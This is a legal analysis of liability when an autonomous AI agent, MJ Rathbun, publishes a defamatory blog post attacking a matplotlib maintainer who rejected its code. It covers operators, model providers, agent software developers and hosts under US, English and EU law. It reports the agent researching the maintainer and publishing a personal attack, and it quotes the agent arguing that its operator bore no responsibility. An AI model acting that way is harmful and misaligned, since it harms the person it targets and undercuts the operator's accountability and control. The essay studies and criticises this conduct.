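American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the formula, a person is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. In an invented example, reading a post takes the operator five minutes, worth $5, and one unread post in 1,000 causes $10,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 a post, so the operator should read them all. If only one unread post in 10,000 causes that damage, the expected damage falls to $1 a post and reading everything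 is no longer worth the cost. But the operator could read only the posts that criticise a named person. If those were one in 20, the cost would average 25 cents a post, still well below $1, so this cheaper precaution could be reasonable even at the lower risk.

The defence also covers only the period before publication. By their own account, the operator responded to news of the negative feedback only by telling the agent to act more professionally, and they kept it running for six days after the article appeared. It is unclear when they first read the article, but on 12 February Shambaugh publicly asked the operator to come forward. A careful person would have read it by then, and removing the page would have taken a few minutes.

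The operator is therefore less to blame than someone who orders an attack, but the defence does not clear them. They were careless before the post appeared. Leaving it up afterwards looks worse, because by then they had been told something was wrong and no longer had to predict it.

### What the agent said about its operator

Before the operator came forward, the agent wrote in a GitHub comment that people were wrong to hold its operator responsible. According to The Shamblog's copy of the comment, it wrote that "a human subordinate can be corrected, retrained, or terminated", whereas an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. It also wrote that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards is less responsible than one who urges restraint beforehand.

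The last point is backwards, because a boss who warned an employee in advance has done something to prevent the harm, unlike one who speaks up only afterwards.

The claim about control is also wrong about what operators can do. An employer usually has to follow procedures before dismissing someone and can't rewrite an employee's personality. MJ Rathbun's operator could edit the persona file, switch models, withdraw the agent's access to the blog or turn off the machine, all without notice. Soon after the agent wrote this comment, its GitHub account went inactive.

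The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes a better version of the argument in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He compares AI agents to the human agents of economics and law, such as brokers and managers, who often know more than the people they work for and have discretion about how to act. Incentives, monitoring and penalties are the usual ways to control human agents, but Kolt argues that they may work poorly on AI agents, whose decisions are fast and hard to interpret. An AI agent has no bonus to lose or career to fear for, so MJ Rathbun had a point in that respect. But an operator who can't deter an agent has more reason to limit what it can do on its own. The operator, unlike the agent, can also pay damages and learn from doing so.

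### Legal routes to the operator

Shambaugh's most direct argument would be that the agent was the operator's tool, so the operator published its post. American law allows for this even if the operator never meant to publish that text. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, a person can publish a statement by communicating it to others through a negligent act. Giving an agent a public blog and reading none of its posts could count as negligent.

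A Canadian tribunal reasoned in a similar way about Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024, holding that it "makes no difference" whether information on the airline's site comes from a static page or a chatbot. It would be odd if operators could avoid liability simply by giving an agent its own name and account, though they might hope that this puts them in a stronger position than Air Canada.

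The Dallas Bar Association (2026) notes that the few lawsuits so far have targeted AI companies, but that future claimants might sue the person behind the prompts or anyone who republishes the output. Courts know how to handle a person who repeats a dubious claim, but have not worked out what counts as negligence when a language model made it up. A University of Tennessee coach's defamation case may provide some guidance, as it is testing how courts treat AI-generated content, according to Satterfield (2026), in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*

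Shambaugh could also claim that the operator was negligent in setting up and supervising the agent. He would have to show that a reasonable operator would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the harm. The combative persona file, the lack of any caution about public posts and the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" would all be evidence. However, American courts generally don't let claimants avoid the limits on defamation claims by relabeling them, so he would probably still have to prove a false statement of fact.

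The logs would be crucial, and the operator has them. Yao argues that if records are missing or selective, a court should be able to draw conclusions against whoever controls the logging, or make that party prove its version of events. This would help Shambaugh a lot, because he can't show what the operator typed that week. But it would be harsh on an ordinary user who deleted old sessions before anyone complained.

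A third route to liability concerns the days after publication. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), somebody had written on the wall of a California tavern's men's room that a woman was promiscuous. Her husband phoned to ask for the writing to be removed, and the bartender said he was busy and would do it when he could. It was still there later that night. An appeals court held that a jury could find the tavern's owners liable for republishing the statement, although they hadn't written it. The operator was in a similar position after the agent reported the criticism, and a web page is easier to remove than writing on a wall, but nobody had yet contacted the operator directly to say that the article was false.

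*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general rules like these can deal with AI without new legislation. In Dickinson's view, liability depends on whether somebody was at fault in publishing a statement or continuing to publish it, so it hardly matters that a machine wrote the post. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic analysis of tort law.

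### Employees, dogs and explosives

Courts may also borrow from the law on other things that people set in motion and can't fully control.

| Comparison | Usual rule | Result for the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The employer is liable for wrongs committed in the course of the job | Probably liable, since blogging was part of the job | A court can ask what an employee knew |
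| Independent contractor | The client is usually not liable for how the contractor works | Probably not liable | A target can sue a contractor, but not a program |
| Dog | In many places, the owner is strictly liable once they know the dog is dangerous | Not liable for the first attack, but liable for the next | The rule is about physical injury |
| Explosives | The user is liable however careful they were | Liable | Keeping a blog is not an unusually dangerous activity |

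Yao favours the contractor comparison when a user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. A user who asks for a speaking slot, for example, hasn't agreed to a five-figure sponsorship, so liability should move towards the company that built an agent with no limits on spending. But the comparison leaves out one reason the contractor rule is fair. The injured person can sue the contractor, which is a separate business and often has its own insurance. If the operator is not liable for an AI agent and the developers also win their case, the target gets nothing.

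Yao also considers the rule that an employer is not liable for an employee who goes off on a "frolic", a serious departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. Yao would apply this rule to an agent that abandons its user's goals, and hold the developer liable instead. In the matplotlib case, Yao sees some drift when the agent turned criticism into a personal attack, but would still make the operator's liability depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and which warning signs they ignored. The drift seems limited, because the agent was blogging about its GitHub activity, as instructed, and had no separate goal of its own.

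The dog and explosives comparisons involve strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* barred liability without fault in defamation cases like this one, at least where the subject is of public concern, so these comparisons can't support an American defamation claim on their own. They are more useful for thinking about blame. Mark, a reader of The Shamblog, summed up the operator's statement as "I only pulled the trigger, but didn't look". Another reader, Criticas, thought it was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. Criticas's comparison fits the evidence better because the operator apparently didn't choose a target, but it still leaves the operator with a good deal of the blame.

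*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that people should not owe a lower duty of care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one. Suppose the operator had hired a student to run the blog, told them to have strong opinions and never back down, and refused to read the posts. If the student had written the article about Shambaugh, few people would say that the operator bore no responsibility.

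### When nobody knew what the post said

In the United States, public figures suing for defamation must prove actual malice, which means that somebody knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. If the operator never read the article, it is hard to identify anyone who did. Shambaugh is probably a private figure, but Colorado requires private figures to prove similar fault when the subject is of public concern.

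The actual malice standard gives operators an incentive not to read their agents' drafts. Suppose that one operator reads a draft, doubts an accusation and publishes it anyway, and another lets an identical article go out unread. The first has probably acted with actual malice and the second may not have, although the second took less care.

The Supreme Court partly closed this gap in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989). It held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, though merely failing to investigate does not. An operator who suspected an agent of inventing accusations and stopped reading to preserve deniability might meet that standard. MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have wanted fewer messages, and there is no public evidence that they suspected anything false before the article appeared.

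An agent's words can't easily be used to prove what its operator or developer believed. Robby Starbuck is trying a similar argument against Google, whose AI allegedly admitted to a bias against him, and Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls the theory "sensational". The agent MJ Rathbun described research as "weaponizable" in its log, but that does not show what its operator believed.

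Ayres and Balkin would change the standard so that the law presumes AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and judges the people who design and use the programs by whether they behaved reasonably. The actual malice standard exists because the fear of lawsuits might silence people with something valuable to say, and a program has no such fear. They would apply ordinary defamation rules to a person who publishes a model's output, but would treat it as actual malice if someone designs a prompt to produce damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not the claims are true.

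Their argument has a weakness, because the operator pays the damages and might decide not to publish. Volokh and other defenders of protection for AI speech stress that readers have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever wrote it. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on his blog at Reason, Volokh argues that AI output should have as much First Amendment protection as the output of the New York Times. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interests don't protect a deliberate lie about a public figure. That is true, but it doesn't show that careless mistakes should get less protection when a machine makes them. American courts also can't simply drop the actual malice rule, because it comes from the Constitution.

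Once a target tells the operator what is false in a post and why, the operator knows about the errors, and leaving the post up becomes much harder to defend. But courts usually judge actual malice at the time of publication, so a claimant would need to persuade them, as in *Hellar*, that keeping the post up was a new publication.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, signed in October 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, limits one version of the operator's defence. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused it autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover operators, model providers and developers of agent software.

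The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with this argument. Its main example is Air Canada's failed attempt. Business groups worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final law addresses this by explicitly allowing evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

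The law therefore removes less of the operator's defence than it may appear to. In a California case, the operator could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted by itself. They could still argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen the article, or that the model provider was mostly at fault. Shambaugh would still have to prove every part of his claim. The technology policy group CITED, which supported the bill, said that the bill did not make cases easier to prove. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. The law might not apply to the matplotlib post, because Shambaugh lives in Colorado and the operator's location is not public.

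Utah passed a similar rule in 2024, but it applies only to the consumer-protection laws that one state agency enforces. A business accused of deceiving customers there can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement. The rule would be of little use to someone suing over a blog post.

### Model providers

*Large Libel Models* (Volokh, 2023) sets out the best-known case for holding AI companies liable for what their models write, though it is mainly about chatbots. A review in the online law journal Jotwell describes two of Volokh's theories. Under the first, a company could be liable to anyone, including public figures, if it learned of a specific false accusation and its model kept repeating it. Under the second, a private person who suffered actual injury could sue over negligent design, much as a customer can sue the maker of a badly designed product.

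Notifying the AI provider works less well against published attacks than against false chatbot answers. If Google learns that its AI is accusing someone of a crime, it can try to block the answer. A provider that learned about the matplotlib post could not remove it from GitHub. It could only suspend the operator's account, and this operator used several providers.

Negligent design is a better fit, but it requires showing what the provider should have done. Ayres and Balkin propose duties to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test models, fix new problems and warn users, and they would hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse. A claimant would need to identify a feasible safeguard that would have stopped this article without blocking legitimate criticism. A model that refused to criticise named people would be useless to journalists. It would be more reasonable,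 but much harder, to build a model that refused only to make claims about people's motives without evidence. Volokh acknowledges that juries would struggle with technical disputes about which designs are feasible.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) argues that AI companies should not have blanket immunity, but that there are many obstacles to holding them liable and the result may depend on how a particular system works. It says courts should consider what designs their rulings would encourage. For instance, a rule that punished companies only for what they knew could discourage them from checking how customers use their models.

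Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) says negligence is hard to prove while norms about reasonable safety practices are still emerging. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always have to look inside the "black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. It is harder to infer fault from a hostile article, because there can be good reasons for a model to write a harsh opinion piece, while running a red light is almost always a mistake.

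Shapira and colleagues mention two other theories from recent scholarship: product liability for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, which would make companies give up profits they earned unfairly at other people's expense. Neither seems promising for one blog post. American product liability mostly covers injuries to people and property, and strict liability for defamatory words would conflict with *Gertz*. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software but don't cover damage to reputation. Unjust enrichment would recover little, because the provider probably earned no more than a few dollars from the session.

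The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. In July 2024, a federal court in California let a discrimination claim against the company proceed. The court treated Workday itself as the employers' agent because they had handed over part of their hiring to it, although the society describes the AI system as the agent. The case shows that a supplier can be liable alongside its customer when it takes over a task. A company that only sells access to a general-purpose model has taken over much less of its customers' work.

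### Rotating providers and open models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid harassment in their usage policies and can suspend customers who break the rules. A breach is harder to detect when an operator switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, because one company may see only the search for information, another only the article, and a third only the apology.

However, rotating models hides a pattern over several weeks better than it hides a single episode. The agent researched Shambaugh and published the article within hours of him rejecting its code, and OpenClaw sends the persona file to the model on every turn. Unless the operator switched models during that time, one provider probably received the file, Shambaugh's closing comment, the search results and the finished article. That might have been enough for the provider to recognise the attack if it had been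 looking, although it can't have a person read millions of sessions.

Usage policies are contracts between the AI company and its customer, so Shambaugh probably couldn't sue to enforce them. They might still be useful as evidence, because a company that bans harassment can hardly claim it never foresaw its models being used to harass people.

An operator can avoid these policies entirely by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour, and running it on their own computer. The developer then can't see the sessions or cut off access, and the operator can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer therefore has to take all its precautions before release. If developers were liable for every later misuse, they would probably stop publishing capable open models, but without any liability they would have little reason to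 test them. Shambaugh wrote at the time that the big laboratories' own controls wouldn't help with open models on personal computers, and called for rules on operator liability and traceable ownership.

### The authors of the agent software

Peter Steinberger and OpenClaw's other developers wrote the software that connected the model to the blog and started it on a schedule, but they didn't supply the model or choose the persona. Yao would focus on whether the software allowed publication "without granular permissions, review gates, or runtime grounding". Runtime grounding means regular checks that the agent is still doing what its user wanted.

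A claimant could point to safer designs that already exist. Yao notes that the coding tools Claude Code and Codex can require approval before they run commands or use the network. These controls were built for technical risks, but the same mechanism could require approval before an agent publishes claims about someone. At least by March 2026, OpenClaw's default persona file included an instruction to be careful with public actions. But this relied on the model to comply, and the operator's version left it out. Nenad N, a reader of The Shamblog who was building and promoting a competing system, rightly complained that the entire safety layer "lived inside that document and nowhere else".

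The developers can also reasonably answer that they gave the software away, the operator configured it, and anyone can change its code. It is a general tool, and most people who let it post online don't attack anyone. Its open-source licence disclaims liability, although that can't bind Shambaugh, who never accepted it. The warning against unrequested public actions helps the developers in court because it suggests that the operator or the agent removed a safeguard, but it also hurts them by showing that they knew about the risk and relied on a line of text to control it.

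Yao would reduce the developer's share of the fault when a user makes an informed choice to run an agent unsupervised. A general setting such as "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a developer whose software lets an agent publish invented accusations. This is a sensible compromise, but so far it is only a proposal.

Dividing the fault can leave the target with little compensation. In Colorado, defendants generally pay only their own share of the damages, and a jury can assign a share to someone who isn't in court. If a jury awarded Shambaugh $50,000 and put 80% of the fault on an operator nobody could identify, 15% on the provider and 5% on the software's developers, he could collect at most $10,000.

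### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour. Designers and operators can't fully do this with a machine that learns, and the machine can't be responsible either, so no one would deserve the blame for some harms. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

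Critics dispute different steps of this argument. Sven Nyholm argues that people remain responsible for machines that act under their supervision and in pursuit of their goals, as a commander does for subordinates. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, because holding people responsible can mean asking them to explain themselves or put things right, as well as blaming them. John Danaher accepts that one kind of gap exists, because people who are harmed often want to punish someone, and after an accident with a machine there may be nobody who deserves punishment.

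The matplotlib case only weakly supports Matthias. The operator couldn't predict the article but could control whether the agent had a blog, whether anyone read its posts and how long it ran. A person who knows that a machine is unpredictable can give it less freedom. The operator may deserve less blame than a human author of the same article, but nobody else has to bear the remaining blame. A falling branch can injure someone without anybody being fully to blame, even if the tree's owner should have inspected it.

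*Operational Agency* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent on a network such as Moltbook picks up a strategy from thousands of other agents, each with its own operator, and then uses it against someone. It may be that no single person's choices explain the harm. The article suggests treating the platform's decision to allow unmoderated contact between agents as a safety decision, for which its owner could owe a duty of care. The owner could then share responsibility, but a court would still have to trace the attack to something the agent read on the platform. Nobody has traced MJ Rathbun's attack to anything it read on Moltbook, although it had spent time there.

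Matthias's argument is strongest for an operator who did everything right. Such an operator might use the default persona file, read every draft that mentions a real person and choose a well-tested model, but a fault could still bypass the approval step and let the agent publish a false accusation. It would be unfair to blame this operator much, and an American court might find nobody negligent. But they would still be the person best placed to remove the article, correct it and apologise. Bernard Williams similarly argued that we would think badly of a lorry driver who ran over a child through no fault of his own and felt no differently about it than a bystander. The careful operator would owe the target at least a prompt correction, and MJ Rathbun's operator, who had been much less careful, left the article online for days.

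## Liability of hosts, platforms and search engines

GitHub is much easier to find than the agent's operator, and it could have removed the matplotlib post within minutes of a complaint. American law gives Shambaugh almost no way to force GitHub to act, while European law gives targets several ways to do so. The difference comes mainly from how each legal system classifies a company that carries other people's content.

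### Publishers, distributors and hosts

Traditional defamation law sorts those who spread a statement by how much control they have over it. A publisher, such as a newspaper, chooses and edits its text and is responsible for it much as the author is. A distributor, such as a bookshop, handles more text than it can read, so it is liable only if it knew or should have known that an item was defamatory. Hosts, which store what other people write and show it to anyone who visits, are newer, and American judges at first disagreed about whether to treat them as publishers or distributors.

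In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor, because it did not review what its forums carried. In 1995 a New York state court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher, because it moderated its message boards. A company that removed some abusive posts risked liability for the ones it missed. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

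Section 230 prevents Shambaugh from suing GitHub over the post as either a publisher or a distributor. Without that protection, he could have sued GitHub as soon as the post appeared if it were classed as a publisher. If it were classed as a distributor, he could first have sent a letter explaining what was false, and GitHub would have been at risk of liability from then on, like the tavern owners in *Hellar v. Bianco* after the husband phoned them.

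### Section 230 step by step

Section 230 appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Crowell's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* sets out the three things a defendant has to show:

1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service".
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the disputed information.
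3. The information came from "another information content provider".

Nearly any website meets the first condition, since the definition covers services that let many users reach a server. The word "uses" also extends the protection to individuals who post on someone else's site.

Defamation claims easily meet the second condition. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous person had advertised T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received many abusive calls and complained to AOL repeatedly. A federal appeals court held that AOL was not liable even after his complaints, because distributor liability is a form of publisher liability. Most American courts have followed this ruling, so telling an American host that a post is false usually creates no legal duty to remove it.

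Most disputes concern the third condition. An information content provider is any "person or entity" responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so one text can have several. To decide whether a website is a provider, courts apply the material-contribution test, asking whether the site helped to make the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the site required people seeking a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the site from a housing discrimination claim over those questions. Section 230 did protect the site over its blank comment box, even though some users wrote discriminatory comments there.

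Section 230 does not shield hosts from federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. If the agent had copied one of Shambaugh's photographs into its article, he could have made a stronger legal demand to remove the photograph than to remove the accusations. The law does protect hosts that remove objectionable material in good faith, so GitHub would have risked little by taking the post down.

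### Who could use it after the matplotlib post

The table applies the law to five possible defendants. The row on social networks for agents is hypothetical, because MJ Rathbun isn't known to have posted the article on one.

| Defendant | Likely protection | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, as host | Strong | Whether anyone counts as the "other" provider |
| Social network for agents | Strong for storing posts | Whether recommending a post is the network's own speech |
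| Operator | Weak | Whether the model's maker is the "other" provider |
| Model provider | Weak | Whether the operator's instructions are the real source |
| Search engine | Strong for links, weak for AI summaries | Whether an accurate summary adds anything unlawful |

GitHub stored the page and displayed it unchanged, which is what Section 230 most clearly protects. GitHub would have a weaker claim to that protection if its own coding agent, Copilot, had written the post.

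A network such as Moltbook also ranks posts. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided in March 2026, scammers had used real people's likenesses in fake investment advertisements on Facebook, and the plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithms had spread these advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case because the algorithms were neutral tools and the scammers alone chose the false content. *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta used the same defence again in August. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states treated TikTok's recommendations as its own speech. A network that only invites agents to post would probably keep its protection, but one that instructed them to name and shame the people who had rejected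 their work might not.

A search engine that links to the post is also well protected. A man sued Google because the preview under a search result joined the end of an entry about a child sex offence to the name of his unrelated case. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Google was not liable because it had only shortened and arranged text from another site. An AI summary is harder to describe that way because it contains new sentences.

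### When no human wrote the words

The phrase "another information content provider" is hard to apply to text written by an agent. An agent is probably neither a person nor an entity, so it can't be the other provider. If the agent acted alone, as the operator claims, and the operator isn't responsible for the text either, the text may have no provider, and a literal reader could conclude that GitHub loses its protection.

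A court would probably avoid this result. The definition requires only partial responsibility, and somebody gave the agent a persona, an account and an order to blog. GitHub's terms of service also require a human to accept responsibility for any automated account. This reasoning protects GitHub by treating the operator as a provider of the text. The operator's best argument under Section 230 is that the operator did not provide the text, but that argument would do the most damage to GitHub's defense, so the two would be on opposite sides if Shambaugh sued both.

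The operator could instead name the company behind the model as the other provider, since a company is an entity. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protects a user who reposts somebody else's article. The operator might argue that they did no more than this, and that they contributed nothing unlawful because the persona file contained no instruction to invent facts. This argument has some force, because the material-contribution test concerns contributions to what makes the content unlawful. Its weakness is that Rosenthal reposted an existing article, whereas nobody had written about Shambaugh's insecurity until the operator's own software did.

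A recent ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, over an AI assistant that shops for users, supports the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit treated the assistant as "a tool, not a person" under the federal hacking statute, and held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). By analogy, an operator whose agent posts to GitHub is the one posting. But the judges expressly left tort claims open. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) also notes that Perplexity's assistant couldn't operate independently, whereas MJ Rathbun worked for days with very little direction.

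This could change if agents gained legal status. In July 2026 Delaware officials proposed a new kind of company, the AIC. Claims Journal describes the proposal as giving corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. An agent inside such a company would act for an "entity", and the company's human founder could name that entity as the other provider. The target could at least sue the company, though the company might have no assets.

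The usual view is that a chatbot's maker creates the text, so Section 230 doesn't protect the company. Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees. Defenders of the companies reply that a model only rearranges what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers that this argument should fail when the false claim didn't exist before the model produced it, and repeats Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have seen before. The statute gives the companies some support, since it counts software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" as an interactive computer service. But such a service can also be a content provider, so this definition doesn't settle whether the companies are protected.

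The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, which the same judge issued on the same day as *Suddeth*. Investors who had lost money alleged that scammers gave Meta's advertising tool a message and that the tool's generative AI produced the images and some of the false text. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced this language without the scammers, but wrote that it was "still the creation of Meta". Goldman suggests this could mean that Section 230 covers a model's output when it repeats existing material but not when it adds something new. The ruling decided only that the claim could proceed, and in June the judge dismissed the case under federal securities law. It is weak authority, though it fits the view that both the person who prompts a model and the company that runs it can be responsible for the result.

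Under that reading, an AI summary that accused Shambaugh of taking bribes would be the search engine's own statement. An accurate summary of the agent's accusations is harder to classify, because the wording is new but the harmful content came from the agent. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a data-broker case that may help targets here. The company, LiveRamp, had assembled files on people for sale, and the court treated it as a provider of those files even though it had not generated everything in them. Goldman reasonably objects to the court's idea that "shaping" content is enough to lose protection, since nearly every search result shapes content in some way.

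Companies themselves may doubt that Section 230 covers generated text. According to a commentator quoted by Fortune (2025), Character.AI did not use it as a defence in a lawsuit over its chatbots. Congress has not clarified the law. A 2023 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have excluded generative AI from Section 230, and a bipartisan Senate bill from December 2025 would repeal the whole section after a delay, but neither has become law.

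### Why an early dismissal matters

Section 230 has protected hosts partly by ending lawsuits before they become expensive. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a case about social media and children, that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued. A company whose Section 230 defence is rejected early in a case therefore usually has to wait for a final judgment before it can appeal.

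Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that hosts will now delete lawful posts to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, and quotes the warning in *Roommates.com* about "death by ten thousand duck-bites". The worry is reasonable for small hosts, but judges can still dismiss weak claims at the start. A claim against GitHub over the matplotlib post would be one of the easier ones to dismiss. The ruling matters more where the law is uncertain, as with AI summaries. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) says courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI early in a case. Blavin helped represent the companies in the August appeal, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the trend.

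### Notice-based rules in England and the European Union

Outside the United States, a host's liability often begins when somebody complains. (American law has a few rules of this kind too. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Act doesn't cover written accusations.)

In England, section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a host a defence if it did not post the statement. The host can lose this defence if the target can't identify the poster well enough to sue, sends a proper complaint, and the host doesn't follow a fixed procedure. Under that procedure, the host has 48 hours, not counting weekends and holidays, to forward the complaint to the poster, who then has five days to reply. If the poster doesn't reply, or wants the statement to stay up but won't give a full name and postal address,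 the host must remove it within another 48 hours. If the poster provides both, the host can leave the statement online, and the target has to pursue the poster.

An agent that checks its own email could answer such a complaint and insist that its article is accurate. But it has no postal address, and the regulations let a host disregard details that are obviously false, so the procedure would lead to removal unless the agent's operator came forward. The procedure would help a complainant less against an agent like Tom. Tom's operator, Bryan Jacobs, is publicly known, so the host could leave the posts up and still keep its defence.

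The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no fixed deadline for hosts to act. Article 6 protects a host from liability if it doesn't know about illegal content, or acts quickly once it does. A complaint counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A complaint about the matplotlib post might not meet that test, because GitHub's staff could hardly tell whether Shambaugh was insecure, as the post claimed. The DSA also bars governments from making hosts monitor everything that users post.

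The host must also be neutral, which according to the law firm De Bandt means not playing an active role that gives it knowledge or control of what it stores. On 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this to Coyote, a driving app that passes on its users' alerts. According to Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour*, a company that uses an algorithm to decide when, how and in what order users' information appears controls that information and loses the exemption. kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026) reports that a month later, in a case about YouTube, the court reached a similar result where a platform shares advertising revenue with a channel and reviews its main content. GitHub should still qualify for the exemption when it simply displays a web page. A network that ranks agents' posts is more likely to lose it, which is nearly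 the opposite of the result in *Suddeth*. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) points out that a host without the exemption isn't automatically liable, because the target still has to prove the claim.

A host might seem to know what an agent's article contains if the host's software scans the article and lets it through. Dreyfus notes that under the DSA, automatic indexing, search and recommendations don't by themselves amount to specific knowledge. In *Bouck*, however, when Meta argued that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements, the judge replied that Meta could not claim ignorance after choosing to hand the work to a program. Goldman considers this too superficial an answer to the question of when a machine knows something.

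### Russmedia

Data protection law may give European targets a stronger claim. In 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement with a woman's photographs and phone number on the Romanian site publi24.ro, stating that she offered sexual services. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) recounts that the site's owner, Russmedia, deleted the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed the award because Russmedia was only a host.

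In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL* (2025), the CJEU held that Russmedia shared responsibility with the advertiser for a woman's personal data in an advertisement on its site, because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, organised how they appeared, and reserved broad rights to reuse them. Before publication, it therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, check whether the advertiser was the person described, and, if not, refuse them unless that person had explicitly consented or another legal exception applied. It also had to take reasonable technical steps to prevent copying. Russmedia could not use the hosting exemption as a defence to a breach of these duties, so deleting the advertisement within an hour was not enough.

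Sensitive data includes information about health, sex life, ethnicity, and political or religious beliefs, and the court held that even false information can be sensitive. The public parts of the matplotlib post probably contain none, since a charge of professional insecurity isn't obviously about health. Revealing a maintainer's depression would be a much clearer case. The duty to collect the poster's identity matters most for agents, because the host would already have the poster's name, whereas an American target has to go to court to get it.

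It is unclear how far the ruling extends beyond advertisements. In *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, Linklaters thinks the same reasoning could apply to ordinary posts and under the DSA. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, considers the judgment dangerous. She imagines posting something false about the politician Marine Le Pen. If Le Pen complains of defamation, the DSA lets Keller learn of the removal and appeal. But if Le Pen frames the same complaint as one about personal data, the platform may have to delete the post without telling Keller. Keller adds that Russmedia did not manage to file a brief, so nobody made the strongest case for small hosts.

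Some lawyers hope that courts will limit the ruling to sensitive data. In Tech Policy Press' *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts*, Keller doubts that this would help much, because a site would still have to check many other posts to find the worst ones. She is probably right about the practical effect. But the duty depends on what a site knows or ought to know, so a host for programmers has a better argument than Russmedia that it had no reason to expect sensitive posts. That argument will weaken if more agents use such hosts to publish attacks.

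### Finding an anonymous operator

An American target who can't sue the host needs the operator's name. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that he had found a few clues to the operator's location and background, but he kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. A target who wanted to go to court would start by saving dated copies of the article and its edit history, and asking the host to keep the account's email address and login records. These records can disappear within months, and a letter alone may not oblige a company outside the lawsuit to keep them.

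The target's next step is to sue an unnamed defendant, usually called John Doe, and ask the judge for permission to send subpoenas. GitHub might provide an email address and the IP address of a rented server. A second subpoena, to the company that rents out the server, might produce the name on the bill. A federal privacy law generally lets such companies hand over account records in a civil case but not the contents of private messages. The target could therefore learn who ran the agent without seeing the instructions they gave it.

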